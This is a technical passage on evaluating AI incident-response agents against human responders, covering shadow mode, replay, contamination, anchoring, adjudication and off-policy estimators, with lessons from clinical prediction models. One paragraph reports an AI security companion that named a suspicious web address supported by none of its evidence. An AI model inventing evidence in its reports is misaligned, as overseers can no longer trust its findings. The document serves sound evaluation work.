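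Hospital alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how much the rule can matter. Epic, a supplier of medical records software, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. The usual measure for such models is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random case with sepsis above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated an AUROC of 0.86 for the model's second version when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, got results from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same version, depending on which of three standard definitions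 of sepsis they used. Each choice is defensible, but someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can more or less choose the score.

### Live incidents and stored ones

Instead of shadowing live incidents, an evaluator can use replay, which runs the agent on stored ones. Replay is much faster, so the evaluator can test three versions of an agent on the same 200 incidents within days, and can include faults that occur once a year. But the agent sees only the evidence that was saved, and some of that was created after the alarm fired.

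Many companies delete detailed logs after a few weeks. The records that remain tend to be those somebody chose to save, such as the error messages an engineer pasted into the ticket, so they already point towards the accepted answer. Datadog's early replay snapshots had this flaw.

Later edits can give the agent information that responders didn't have at the time. For example, someone may rename the ticket from "checkout errors" to "checkout errors after certificate expiry", add the fault to a runbook, or commit a fix to the code that the agent will search. Filtering by the time of the event doesn't remove this information, so the evaluator needs the time each record became available and the earlier version of anything edited since. Tickets can also mislead the agent, because responders write down hypotheses as they go and don't always correct the ones they abandon.

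*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a study of incident summaries at Google, used tickets from 2022 and 2023 to reduce the risk that a language model had played a part in the original investigation. This worked because the study's model needed only the text of the ticket. At most companies, an agent that has to query telemetry can't use incidents that old, and another agent may have helped investigate the recent incidents it could use.

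Medical researchers call shadow mode a silent trial, and their experience suggests that scores on stored cases tend to be too high. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on the original data to 0.50 on live patients. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases. A change in log format could lower an incident agent's performance in the same way, and replaying old logs would not reveal the drop.

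That example is extreme, but a fall in performance is common. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 groups of models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. Four studies published results from both stored data and a silent trial, and performance fell in all four. That is a small sample, though, and the review counted a drop in any one of three measures as a fall in performance.

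Only seven of the 14 groups ran a silent trial with a quantitative evaluation. The median length was 3.5 months, which could easily miss an online shop's busiest season. Only one study reported the model's performance in both the silent trial and live use, and performance fell again in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and wide variation in how researchers report them.

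The performance figures in van der Vegt's review also measure only how well the models predicted patient outcomes, not how well doctors and nurses predicted them for the same patients. An organisation choosing between an agent and its human responders needs both measurements, so copying the medical design isn't enough.

An organisation can check its replays by running the agent in shadow mode on live incidents for a month, then replaying the same incidents some weeks later. If the agent scores 70% live and 80% in replay, and repeated runs show that chance doesn't explain the difference, other replay scores are probably too high as well.

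### Where the two paths separate

Shadow mode can show whether the agent finds the cause and which action it would take first, but not what that action would have done.

Let $t_H$ be the time when the responder first changes the system, and $t_A$ the time when the agent first proposes to change it. Until

$$\min(t_H, t_A),$$

the agent sees what it would have seen if it had been working alone. If the responder acts first, everything the agent reads from then on comes from a system that the responder has altered. If the agent would have acted first, its later queries show a system in which its own action never happened. In both cases the rest of its trajectory is a record of something that would not have occurred in the agent-alone arrangement.

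In a hypothetical incident, a payment service slows down at 02:00 because a new release opens database connections and never closes them. By 02:04 the agent gives a connection leak a 50% chance and a surge in traffic 30%. It plans to list the service's open connections, which would show whether there is a leak. At 02:06 the engineer restarts the service, and payments recover within two minutes. The agent's query runs at 02:07 and finds 12 open connections, when it would have found 500 before the restart. The agent rejects the leak explanation and concludes that traffic surged. Two days later, open connections build up again and somebody finds the leak.

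The evaluator should record the agent's final diagnosis as undetermined, because the engineer destroyed the evidence and we can't know whether the agent would have run the query in time and understood the result. Only the agent's hypothesis from 02:04 can be fairly scored, and it put the true cause first but with 50% confidence. We also can't know how long the outage would have lasted under the agent. The engineer restored payments by 02:08 without knowing the cause, and an agent that spent ten more minutes gathering evidence might have cost the company more.

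Dropping such incidents would leave the ones in which responders took longer to act, and these are probably harder. So the evaluator should report how many incidents would have been dropped, and score the agent's last hypothesis before the split for all incidents. It also helps if the restart command first saves the list of connections and running tasks. This takes seconds and is useful to the engineer who writes the review.

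Sometimes the agent and the responder choose different first actions. If the responder restarts the service and the agent would have rolled back the release, the record contains only the effect of the restart. Estimating the rollback's effect requires other incidents in which someone rolled back a release, and a statistical correction for how those incidents differ from this one. *AI as an intervention* makes a similar distinction in medicine between silent trials, which measure how a model behaves under live conditions, and off-policy evaluation.

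If the agent and the human choose the same action at about the same time, the outcome is reasonable evidence about both decisions. But they agree like this most often in routine incidents, so the success rate in these cases is weak evidence of the agent's judgement when the right action is unclear.

### When responders see the agent's answer

People who see a suggestion before deciding tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced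 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 errors give an automation bias rate of about 7%, which time pressure did not change.

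The two results are closer than they look because they are shares of different totals. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong, so in many of them the AI could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues counted only the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experts in the tumour study also made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. That is a good reason to have responders write down their own diagnosis early, although the two tasks differ too much to prove that it helps.

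Anchoring inflates the agent's score, as it did with the crowdworkers' tags. Suppose the agent is wrong on 30 of 100 incidents, and responders working unaided would find the true cause in 24 of those. If the responders see the agent's answers first, they accept all 70 correct ones, but they also accept the wrong answer in 12 of the 24 incidents they would have got right. The tickets then match the agent's diagnosis in 82 incidents, so an agent with a true accuracy of 70% scores 82%.

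Shadow mode keeps the agent from influencing human decisions only while its output stays hidden. People who look at the output usually mean well. For example, an engineer who helped build the agent may be on call during a serious outage and open its log to see what it has found. That may be the right thing to do, so a ban is unrealistic. It is better to log every access to the agent's output and move the affected incidents from the human-alone group to the human-with-agent group.

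### When the agent sees the responders' work

Contamination of the agent's answers by the engineers' work is harder to notice, because it makes the agent look skilled. An agent with access to the incident channel may read "looks like DNS again" and report a DNS fault two minutes later. Even without the channel, it may see that someone has paged the database team, or find the engineer's queries in the logs.

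*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in the first version of Epic's sepsis model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model's inputs include treatments such as antibiotics, and in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for it. A high score could therefore mean only that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues recalculated the model's performance with progressively earlier cut-offs.

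| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, the model did no better than chance. Leakage doesn't explain the whole decline, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less information about the patient. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Between the last two rows of the table, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A good part of the final drop in Epic's AUROC may therefore come from having less data.

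The second version of the model does much better on the same test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that restricting predictions to the time before clinicians recognised sepsis lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 at four hospital systems, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, excluding predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. Excluding predictions made after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors order when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. But a measure of the model's precision rose at the same time, which suggests that this restriction also changed the mix of patients.

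For an incident agent, the equivalent is to score its last hypothesis before responders left any trace it could have read, whether a message, a page to another team or a change to the system. This is stricter than incident.io's rule, which requires a hypothesis before responders have established the cause. By then, they may have been discussing the right answer for half an hour.

With replay, the evaluator can run a test that Kamran and colleagues could not run with patients. The evaluator gives the agent all the telemetry up to a later time but removes the chat, the ticket comments and the records of human queries. If accuracy stays high, the agent was using the extra time to investigate. If it falls back to the earlier level, the agent was probably getting the answer from what people wrote and queried. The evaluator can't remove the effects of human actions on the system itself, so the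 test works only up to the first restart or rollback.

### A comparison of incident summaries

In the Google study, Kramer and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise the tickets for 50 closed security incidents, ten each of five types. They withheld from the model the summaries that human analysts had written at the time. Between July and December 2024, 15 analysts read the tickets and chose between the two summaries of each, which were labelled only A and B and shown in random order. The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%).

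Hiding who wrote each summary seems to have worked at least some of the time, because one analyst complained of "hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written. Analysts preferred the human summary in 79% of comparisons for malware but were evenly split for phishing and cryptocurrency mining. They found factual errors in 42% of the model's summaries and 4% of the human ones, but in 41% of comparisons they said the model included useful details that the human had left out.

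The team then had analysts edit the model's drafts, and two new judges compared 75 of the edited summaries with the originals. The judges preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%. The drafts may not have caused this improvement, because the originals came from analysts who had an incident to close, while the edited versions came from study participants whose only task was to write a good summary. In the same experiment, analysts had also written 67 summaries from scratch. Comparing the edited drafts with those would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of having time to write.

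The model was also old, and newer models would probably make fewer factual errors. But Gemini worked from the analysts' own notes, including their comments on the cause, and a better model would not change that. This is fair when the task is to summarize those notes, though it means that the 61% measures how well each side wrote up a human investigation, not how well an agent would have investigated.

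### Checking disagreements and agreements

After a shadow run, the evaluator has the agent's answer and the human responder's answer for each case, and must decide which answers are right without assuming that the human's are. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts verdicts for analysts in a security operations centre. In seven tickets, the companion called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign, but a review found only one clear error by the companion. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their IP address. Password-stealing malware also uses such sites, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. The companion looked up that program, although nothing connected it to the computer.

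The analysts were not necessarily wrong in the other six, since some evidence supports either verdict. The analysts could read the companion's drafts, so this was not shadow mode. But a rule that treated the human as correct would have counted seven errors against the companion.

Adjudication is a separate investigation to settle the cause. It works best when the adjudicator does not know which answer is the agent's and which is the human's. Someone else should first rewrite both answers in the same format, because an agent's prose is easy to recognise. The adjudicator should write down a cause before reading either answer, and then mark each one right, wrong or impossible to determine.

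Adjudicating only the disagreements is tempting because it saves so much work, and it is enough to show who is better. Suppose the agent and the responders give the same answer in $M$ of $N$ incidents, and a share $e$ of those shared answers is wrong. Among the disagreements, the agent is right $a$ times and the responders $h$ times. Then

$$\text{agent's accuracy} = \frac{M(1-e)+a}{N}, \qquad \text{responders' accuracy} = \frac{M(1-e)+h}{N},$$

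and the difference between them is $(a-h)/N$, whatever $e$ may be.

But whether the agent is good enough to work alone depends on its accuracy, which does depend on $e$. Suppose the agent and the responders agree on 400 of 500 incidents. Of the 100 disagreements, the agent is right in 45, the responders in 35 and neither in 20. If every agreement is correct, the agent scores 89% and the responders 87%. If the evaluator instead adjudicates a random 50 of the agreements and finds ten wrong, the best estimate of $e$ is 20%, which puts the agent at 73% and the responders at 71%. The agent is still two points ahead, but it gets about one incident in four wrong instead of one in nine.

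Shared errors are likely when the agent and the engineer read the same misleading dashboard. The sample of agreements has to be random, since picking the ones that look doubtful would inflate the estimate of $e$. It is also best to mix the sampled agreements with the disagreements, so that adjudicators don't treat them as a formality. With fifty cases, the 95% confidence interval for $e$ runs from about 11% to 33%, which puts the agent's accuracy between 63% and 80%. An organisation that requires 75% would need to check more cases.

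Adjudicators should read the agent's trajectory as well as its answer. The security companion's transcripts contained failures that comparing verdicts could not reveal. In one ticket, the agent named as suspicious a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any of its search results. An agent can reach the right verdict with invented evidence like this. If this agent had had the authority to act, it might have blocked the address.

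## Estimating the agent's results from records of human decisions

Off-policy evaluation aims to estimate whether the agent's actions would have worked, which shadow mode does not show. A policy here is any rule for choosing actions, and the methods estimate one policy's results from records of another's decisions. Websites use them to judge a new way of choosing articles or advertisements before showing its choices to visitors.

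Suppose a service has had 1,000 similar incidents, and responders always began by either rolling back the latest release or restarting the servers. They rolled back 800 times, which fixed the problem in 720 cases (90%), and restarted 200 times, which fixed it in 120 (60%). Their overall success rate was 84%. In shadow mode, the agent would have rolled back in 30% of these incidents and restarted in 70%. Assume for now that each action would have worked as often for the agent as it did for the responders.

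### Keeping the incidents where the choices match

The simplest method, replay matching, keeps only the incidents in which the agent chose what the responder chose, and averages their results. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed it for the front page of Yahoo in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, and its estimates there agreed well with live tests. They proved that it gives the right answer on average if the original system picked among $K$ articles uniformly at random. Whichever article a new system picks, it then has a one in $K$ chance of matching the logged choice, so the matching events are a fair sample. Collecting 1,000 matching events therefore takes about $1{,}000K$ records.

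Matching gives a biased estimate here because responders do not choose at random. The agent agrees with them on 240 of the 800 rollbacks and 140 of the 200 restarts. On average, 300 of those 380 incidents, or 79%, ended well. This is too high because rollbacks make up 63% of the matching incidents, but the agent would roll back in only 30% of incidents overall.

Li and colleagues note that rejection sampling can correct for this but requires more data. In this example, the evaluator would randomly discard three out of every four matching rollbacks. This leaves 60 rollbacks and 140 restarts, the proportions in which the agent chooses them, and on average 138 of the 200 succeed. The resulting estimate, 69%, is correct but is based on only a fifth of the records.

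### Weighting the incidents

Inverse propensity weighting keeps every incident and changes how much each one counts. Let $x$ be everything on record when the alarm fires, $a$ the action the responder took, and $r$ the result, which is 1 if the action fixed the problem and 0 if not. The propensity $\mu(a \mid x)$ is the probability that responders take action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\nu(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent would. For $n$ incidents, the estimate of the agent's success rate is

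$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\nu(a_k \mid x_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid x_k)}.$$

An action that the agent would take twice as often as the responders did therefore counts double. Each rollback has a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each restart has a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.375 \times 720 + 3.5 \times 120}{1{,}000} = 69\%,$$

which is 15 points below the responders' 84%.

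Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because most of it now rests on the 200 restarts. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{2{,}562.5} \approx 390.$$

The 1,000 records provide about as much information as 390 incidents handled by the agent itself. The 95% margin of error on the estimate is 6.5 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ lowers it to about five points but introduces a small bias. If the agent had handled all 1,000 incidents, the margin would be under three points.

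### Predicting outcomes and correcting the predictions

The direct method uses no weights. The evaluator fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts how likely each action is to succeed in each situation, then averages its predictions over the actions the agent would choose:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_a \nu(a \mid x_k)\,\hat r(x_k,a).$$

With one kind of incident and two actions, this is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60%, or 69% again. With real incidents, the model must generalise from hundreds of details in the logs, and it has the fewest examples of the actions that responders avoid and the agent prefers. More data may not help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), or *Winner's Curse* for short, points out that a model of the wrong form gives biased predictions even with unlimited data.

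The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighting to correct them by the errors the model made on recorded incidents:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_k,\nu) + w_k\big(r_k - \hat r(x_k,a_k)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r(x_k,\nu)$ is the model's prediction for incident $k$, averaged over the agent's choices. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that this estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors.

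In the example, suppose the model estimates that restarts succeed 70% of the time instead of 60%, and the evaluator thinks responders restart 25% of the time instead of 20%.

| Method | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 76.0% | +7.0 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 62.4% | −6.6 |
| Doubly robust | 70.4% | +1.4 |

The agent would restart in 70% of incidents, the model is off by 10 points for restarts, and the true propensity is a fifth lower than the estimate. The remaining error is therefore 0.7 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.4 points.

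Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets with known correct answers, revealing only the result of one randomly chosen action in each case. They knew the propensities exactly, so weighting and the doubly robust method were both unbiased. The doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method, which used a simple linear model, was much more biased.

The combination will probably help less when evaluating incident agents. Both models learn from the same logs, so an incident that the logs describe badly is likely to cause large errors in both, and the product of those errors will also be large. Using the estimates to choose among versions of an agent also tends to favor a version whose estimate is too high by chance. Choosing the version on half of the incidents and estimating its success rate on the other half removes this bias from the estimate.

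### Several actions in a row

Many incidents take more than one action, and a trajectory's weight is then the product of the weights for each step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\nu(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. If an incident consists of five independent steps like the one in the example, the effective sample size falls to $0.39^5$ of the records, or about 0.9%. A thousand trajectories then carry the information of about nine.

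The agent would restart at all five steps in 17% of its trajectories, but responders would do so in only one in 3,125. Each such trajectory has a weight of 525. If 1,000 records contain none, which has a 73% chance of happening, the calculated effective sample size is too high because the trajectories that should dominate the estimate are missing. One check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but would be about 0.83 without any five-restart trajectories.

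The doubly robust method reduces this problem but does not remove it. Its correction uses the same weights, so it also depends on the effective sample size (*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, 2021).

Shadow mode can shorten the chain of steps that need weights. If the agent runs its own queries on the live incident, the evaluator needs weights only for changes to the system, even if the agent runs 50 queries before making one. Weighting only the first change shortens the chain to one step, but then the result estimates how incidents would go if the agent chose the first change and people handled the rest. Those outcomes may be much better than the agent would achieve alone.

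### What incident records leave out

All of these methods assume that the evaluator knows or can estimate how likely responders were to take each action. An advertising system can log that probability each time it shows an advertisement, which Dudík and colleagues call perfect logging, but on-call responders don't record how likely they were to restart a server. Advertising logs can also lack these probabilities, and *Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with that case.

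The evaluator must therefore fit a second model that predicts the responder's action from the record. If the model is well calibrated, responders will have chosen a restart in about 20% of the incidents to which it gives a 20% chance of one. Errors matter most when propensities are small. If the true chance of a restart is 4% and the model estimates 2%, each incident where the responder chose a restart counts twice as much as it should.

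Differences between engineers help with this. If one engineer usually restarts and another usually rolls back, and a rota decides who is on call, similar incidents get different actions for reasons unrelated to the fault. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) pools records from up to five decision-makers in this way. Its weighting method was generally accurate when the propensities were known, and a doubly robust version tended to do best when they had to be estimated. But those decision-makers were artificial, and each sometimes acted at random, which engineers may not do.

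To check for bad propensities, the evaluator should sort the incidents by weight, calculate what share of the total weight the ten largest carry, and read those ten tickets. A very large weight often means that the model missed an obvious reason for the responder's choice, such as a broken rollback tool mentioned in the ticket. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but adds bias, so it is best to report the result with and without the cap.

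A second difficulty is that responders know things that the log omits. Suppose they restarted only when something a colleague said led them to recognise a kind of fault that a restart clears 60% of the time. In the other 800 incidents, a restart would have worked only 20% of the time. The agent cannot tell the two kinds apart, so its restarts would work in

$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 28\%$$

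of cases. If a rollback would have worked in half of the 200 incidents where people restarted, the agent's rollbacks would succeed 82% of the time, and its true success rate would be 44%. All three estimators would still give 69%, and the effective sample size would still be 390. The error can also go the other way. If people restart only when an incident already looks hopeless, the same methods will underestimate an agent that restarts early.

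No calculation on these records can reveal the problem, because the data are the same whether or not the hidden knowledge exists. The evaluator can instead pick 30 restarts and 30 rollbacks that look alike on record and ask the responders why they chose differently. Another useful check is to estimate one team's known success rate from another team's records. A wrong estimate shows that the adjustment is failing, but a right one proves little if both teams rely on the same unrecorded information.

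The third difficulty is that some of the agent's actions have no human precedent. Overlap is the condition that every action the agent might take was sometimes taken in similar recorded cases. Two people rarely type exactly the same commands, so the evaluator has to group actions into categories such as rollback, restart or adding servers. Broad categories increase overlap, but they treat an agent's rollback after four minutes as the same action as an engineer's rollback after forty. The engineer's rollback may have worked better because the engineer had first confirmed the cause.

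Evaluators can check whether the records support an estimate by measuring the share of the agent's actions that responders never took in similar incidents. Suppose that in 12% of incidents the agent would first switch off a single feature, which no responder has ever tried. With the basic weighting formula, these actions are effectively treated as failures because no recorded incidents represent them. Dividing by the total weight, rather than by the number of incidents, amounts to assuming that they succeed as often as the agent's other actions. The direct method extrapolates their success rate from rollbacks and restarts. No evidence supports any of these figures, so the evaluator can only set bounds on the results for that 12%.

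### The critique from intensive care

Treating sepsis, like handling a long incident, involves a series of decisions with one outcome at the end. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, doctors could choose among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers trained a treatment policy on 80% of the patients and estimated its results on the other 3,855.

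On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had received exactly the treatments that the policy recommended, so all the others had a weight of zero. Those 25 also had shorter stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatments of just 167 patients. These counts overstate the effective sample size, because they include every patient with a weight above zero, regardless of how uneven the weights were.

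One weighting method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others, including the doctors' own decisions. The only patients who matched this policy were those to whom doctors had given neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. An incident agent that never acted could earn an excellent score in the same way, because it would match the alerts that people left alone, many of which cleared by themselves.

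The direct method did no better. It valued the trained policy at about 70, on a scale where the doctors scored about 30 and a score of 50 already implied that every patient survived.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut, which plots the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the two agreed, but this is weak evidence for the policy, because choosing doses at random and never treating anyone both produced similar curves. The sickest patients were more likely to die, and they received the largest doses, which were usually far from the recommendation. A vendor's chart showing that incidents end best when engineers follow the agent's advice has the same weakness if engineers depart from the advice mainly in difficult incidents.

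These failures can also occur with short sequences of decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated treatment policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients, with two decisions per patient and six possible treatments. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Rhee therefore relied on a fitted model of outcomes, which put the learned policy ahead of the doctors by 0.0101. This gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but it was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients. When Rhee then scored patients against the outcomes predicted from their condition on arrival, the gain fell to 0.0025, which was indistinguishable from zero.

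An evaluator can run the same check by scoring each outage as its actual length minus the length expected from the initial alarm. This subtracts the same amount from the agent's and the responders' averages, so it can't change the true difference between them. If the estimated difference changes a lot, the model's estimates probably mix the severity of incidents with the skill of whoever handled them. Rhee appears to have retrained the policy for each scoring method, so a change in the policy may explain part of the drop in that study.

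### When to stop

Rhee proposes that evaluators trust weighting only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records. That threshold comes from experience with a single registry, and a percentage alone doesn't guarantee a large enough sample. With 200 incidents, the threshold is 20, and a success rate estimated from 20 incidents has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. It makes more sense to decide how many incidents a direct test of the agent would need, and not to trust weighting if the effective sample size is smaller.

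The evaluator should also stop the evaluation if a handful of incidents carries most of the weight and removing them changes the result substantially, or if responders say they based their choices on factors that are missing from the log and likely to affect the outcome. Either problem can occur even when the effective sample size is adequate, and a more complicated estimator will not fix it.

Researchers can sometimes ask a smaller question instead. Gottesman and colleagues advise evaluating only actions that people have taken, and policies close to existing practice. For example, the records may contain too little data to estimate how an agent would handle every incident, but enough to estimate what would happen if it chose between rollback and restart for one common fault and people handled everything else. Researchers can also use the estimates to choose, say, two of ten versions of an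 agent for a live trial, as *Beyond IPS* proposes for advertising.

### Methods for language-model agents

The weights are even less stable for agents that act by writing text, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of thousands of words. Two methods from 2026 avoid these weights by replacing the overlap assumption with others.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a world model, a learned simulator of how the environment responds to actions. It is a diffusion model, which generates each response by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The agent reads a simulated observation and chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and this repeats until the task ends. The estimate of the agent's results is the average predicted result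 over many such runs.

They tested it on four simulated environments, including a text-based household and an online shop, with between 256 and 744 recorded trajectories for each world model. For most comparisons, they made five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real test environment to get the true ranking, then used rank correlation to measure how well each method reproduced it. A correlation of +1 means the ranking was perfect, and −1 means it was reversed.

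| Method | Mean rank correlation over six comparisons |
|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | +0.82 |
| Weighting, divided by the total weight | +0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Weighting, basic formula | −0.61 |

The failure of the weighting methods is unsurprising because the ratios between the agents' probabilities for a trajectory spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The world model's results are encouraging, but five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions, and one of them has a confidence interval from −0.91 to +1.00. Ranking agents by how often they act at random is also easier than ranking two competent agents. More importantly, a correct ranking does not show an organisation choosing between an agent and its responders whether the best agent succeeds 69% or 84% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the absolute values were accurate.

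The method assumes that the simulator responds to the agent's actions as the real system would. The records need not contain the agent's whole sequence of actions, but they must contain enough similar steps for the simulator to learn from, and the tests did not cover agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the records. Liu and colleagues state that, with a perfect model of the records, the simulated trajectories would follow exactly the same distribution as the agent's real ones. Their derivation omits a division by the original agent's action probabilities, so the claim does not hold in general, and the support for the method comes from its test results. The simulator also needs access to the agent's internal calculations, which an organisation that rents its model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

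Simulators trained on incident archives can overestimate an agent's success, because nearly every recorded incident was eventually resolved. *GroundedDream* (2026), a study of robots, found that two existing world models systematically overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. The paper attributes this to training mainly on successful demonstrations, which leaves a simulator predicting success too often when a policy departs from those demonstrations.

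Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, address a different problem, in which people have graded an older model's answers but not a newer model's. Language models acting as judges score both sets. The method then estimates how wrong the judges are about the new answers from how wrong they were about similar old ones. To measure similarity, it converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, to choose weights $w_i^*$ that make the old answers resemble the new ones as closely as possible. The estimate is

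$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^*\big(g^*(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big),$$

where $\hat g$ is the judges' score, $g^*$ is the human grade, the $\tilde z_j$ are the $N$ new answers and the $z_i$ are the $n$ old ones. This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with similarity of meaning in place of the ratio of probabilities.

Xiang and colleagues used it to estimate how often people would prefer a model's answers to its rivals' answers. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, from using a weighted average of the judges' scores.

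| Answers to evaluate | Basic weighting | Doubly robust | Correction without weights | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 26.3 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

Optimal transport had the smallest error in every row, but its errors varied more from run to run than the other methods' errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard deviation was 7.7 points. With a simpler embedding based on word counts, the doubly robust method beat optimal transport in one of four comparisons and tied it in another. An error of ten points would also hide most of the 15-point gap between the agent and the responders in the rollback example.

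This method requires overlap between the answers' embeddings rather than between the exact answers. It also requires the judges' errors to change smoothly, so that answers with similar meanings have similar errors. Diagnoses can easily violate the second condition. "Requests doubled because a cache was lost" and "requests doubled because demand rose" are close in wording, but a judge might be right about one and wrong about the other. The method also handles only single answers, not sequences of actions. It therefore best suits an organisation that has adjudicated an old agent's written diagnoses and wants a first estimate for the new agent replacing it.

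Another approach, used in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), is to restore an agent's tools to their state at the time of a recorded decision, then continue once with the action the agent took and once with a different one. This measures the effect of the action directly, but it requires a snapshot that reproduces the environment exactly. An organisation can take such a snapshot of a test copy of its service, but could hardly take one of a live payment system with thousands of connected customers.

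Simulation alone does not solve the problem of unrecorded knowledge either. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study usage logs in which the same hidden factors affect which language model people choose and how they rate its answers. They prove that a small randomized experiment combined with a simulator is enough to recover each model's true value, and that adding the large log only makes the estimate more precise. For an incident agent, the experiment would assign some incidents at random, which would also provide the known propensities that human records lack.

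## Setting bounds when some outcomes were never observed

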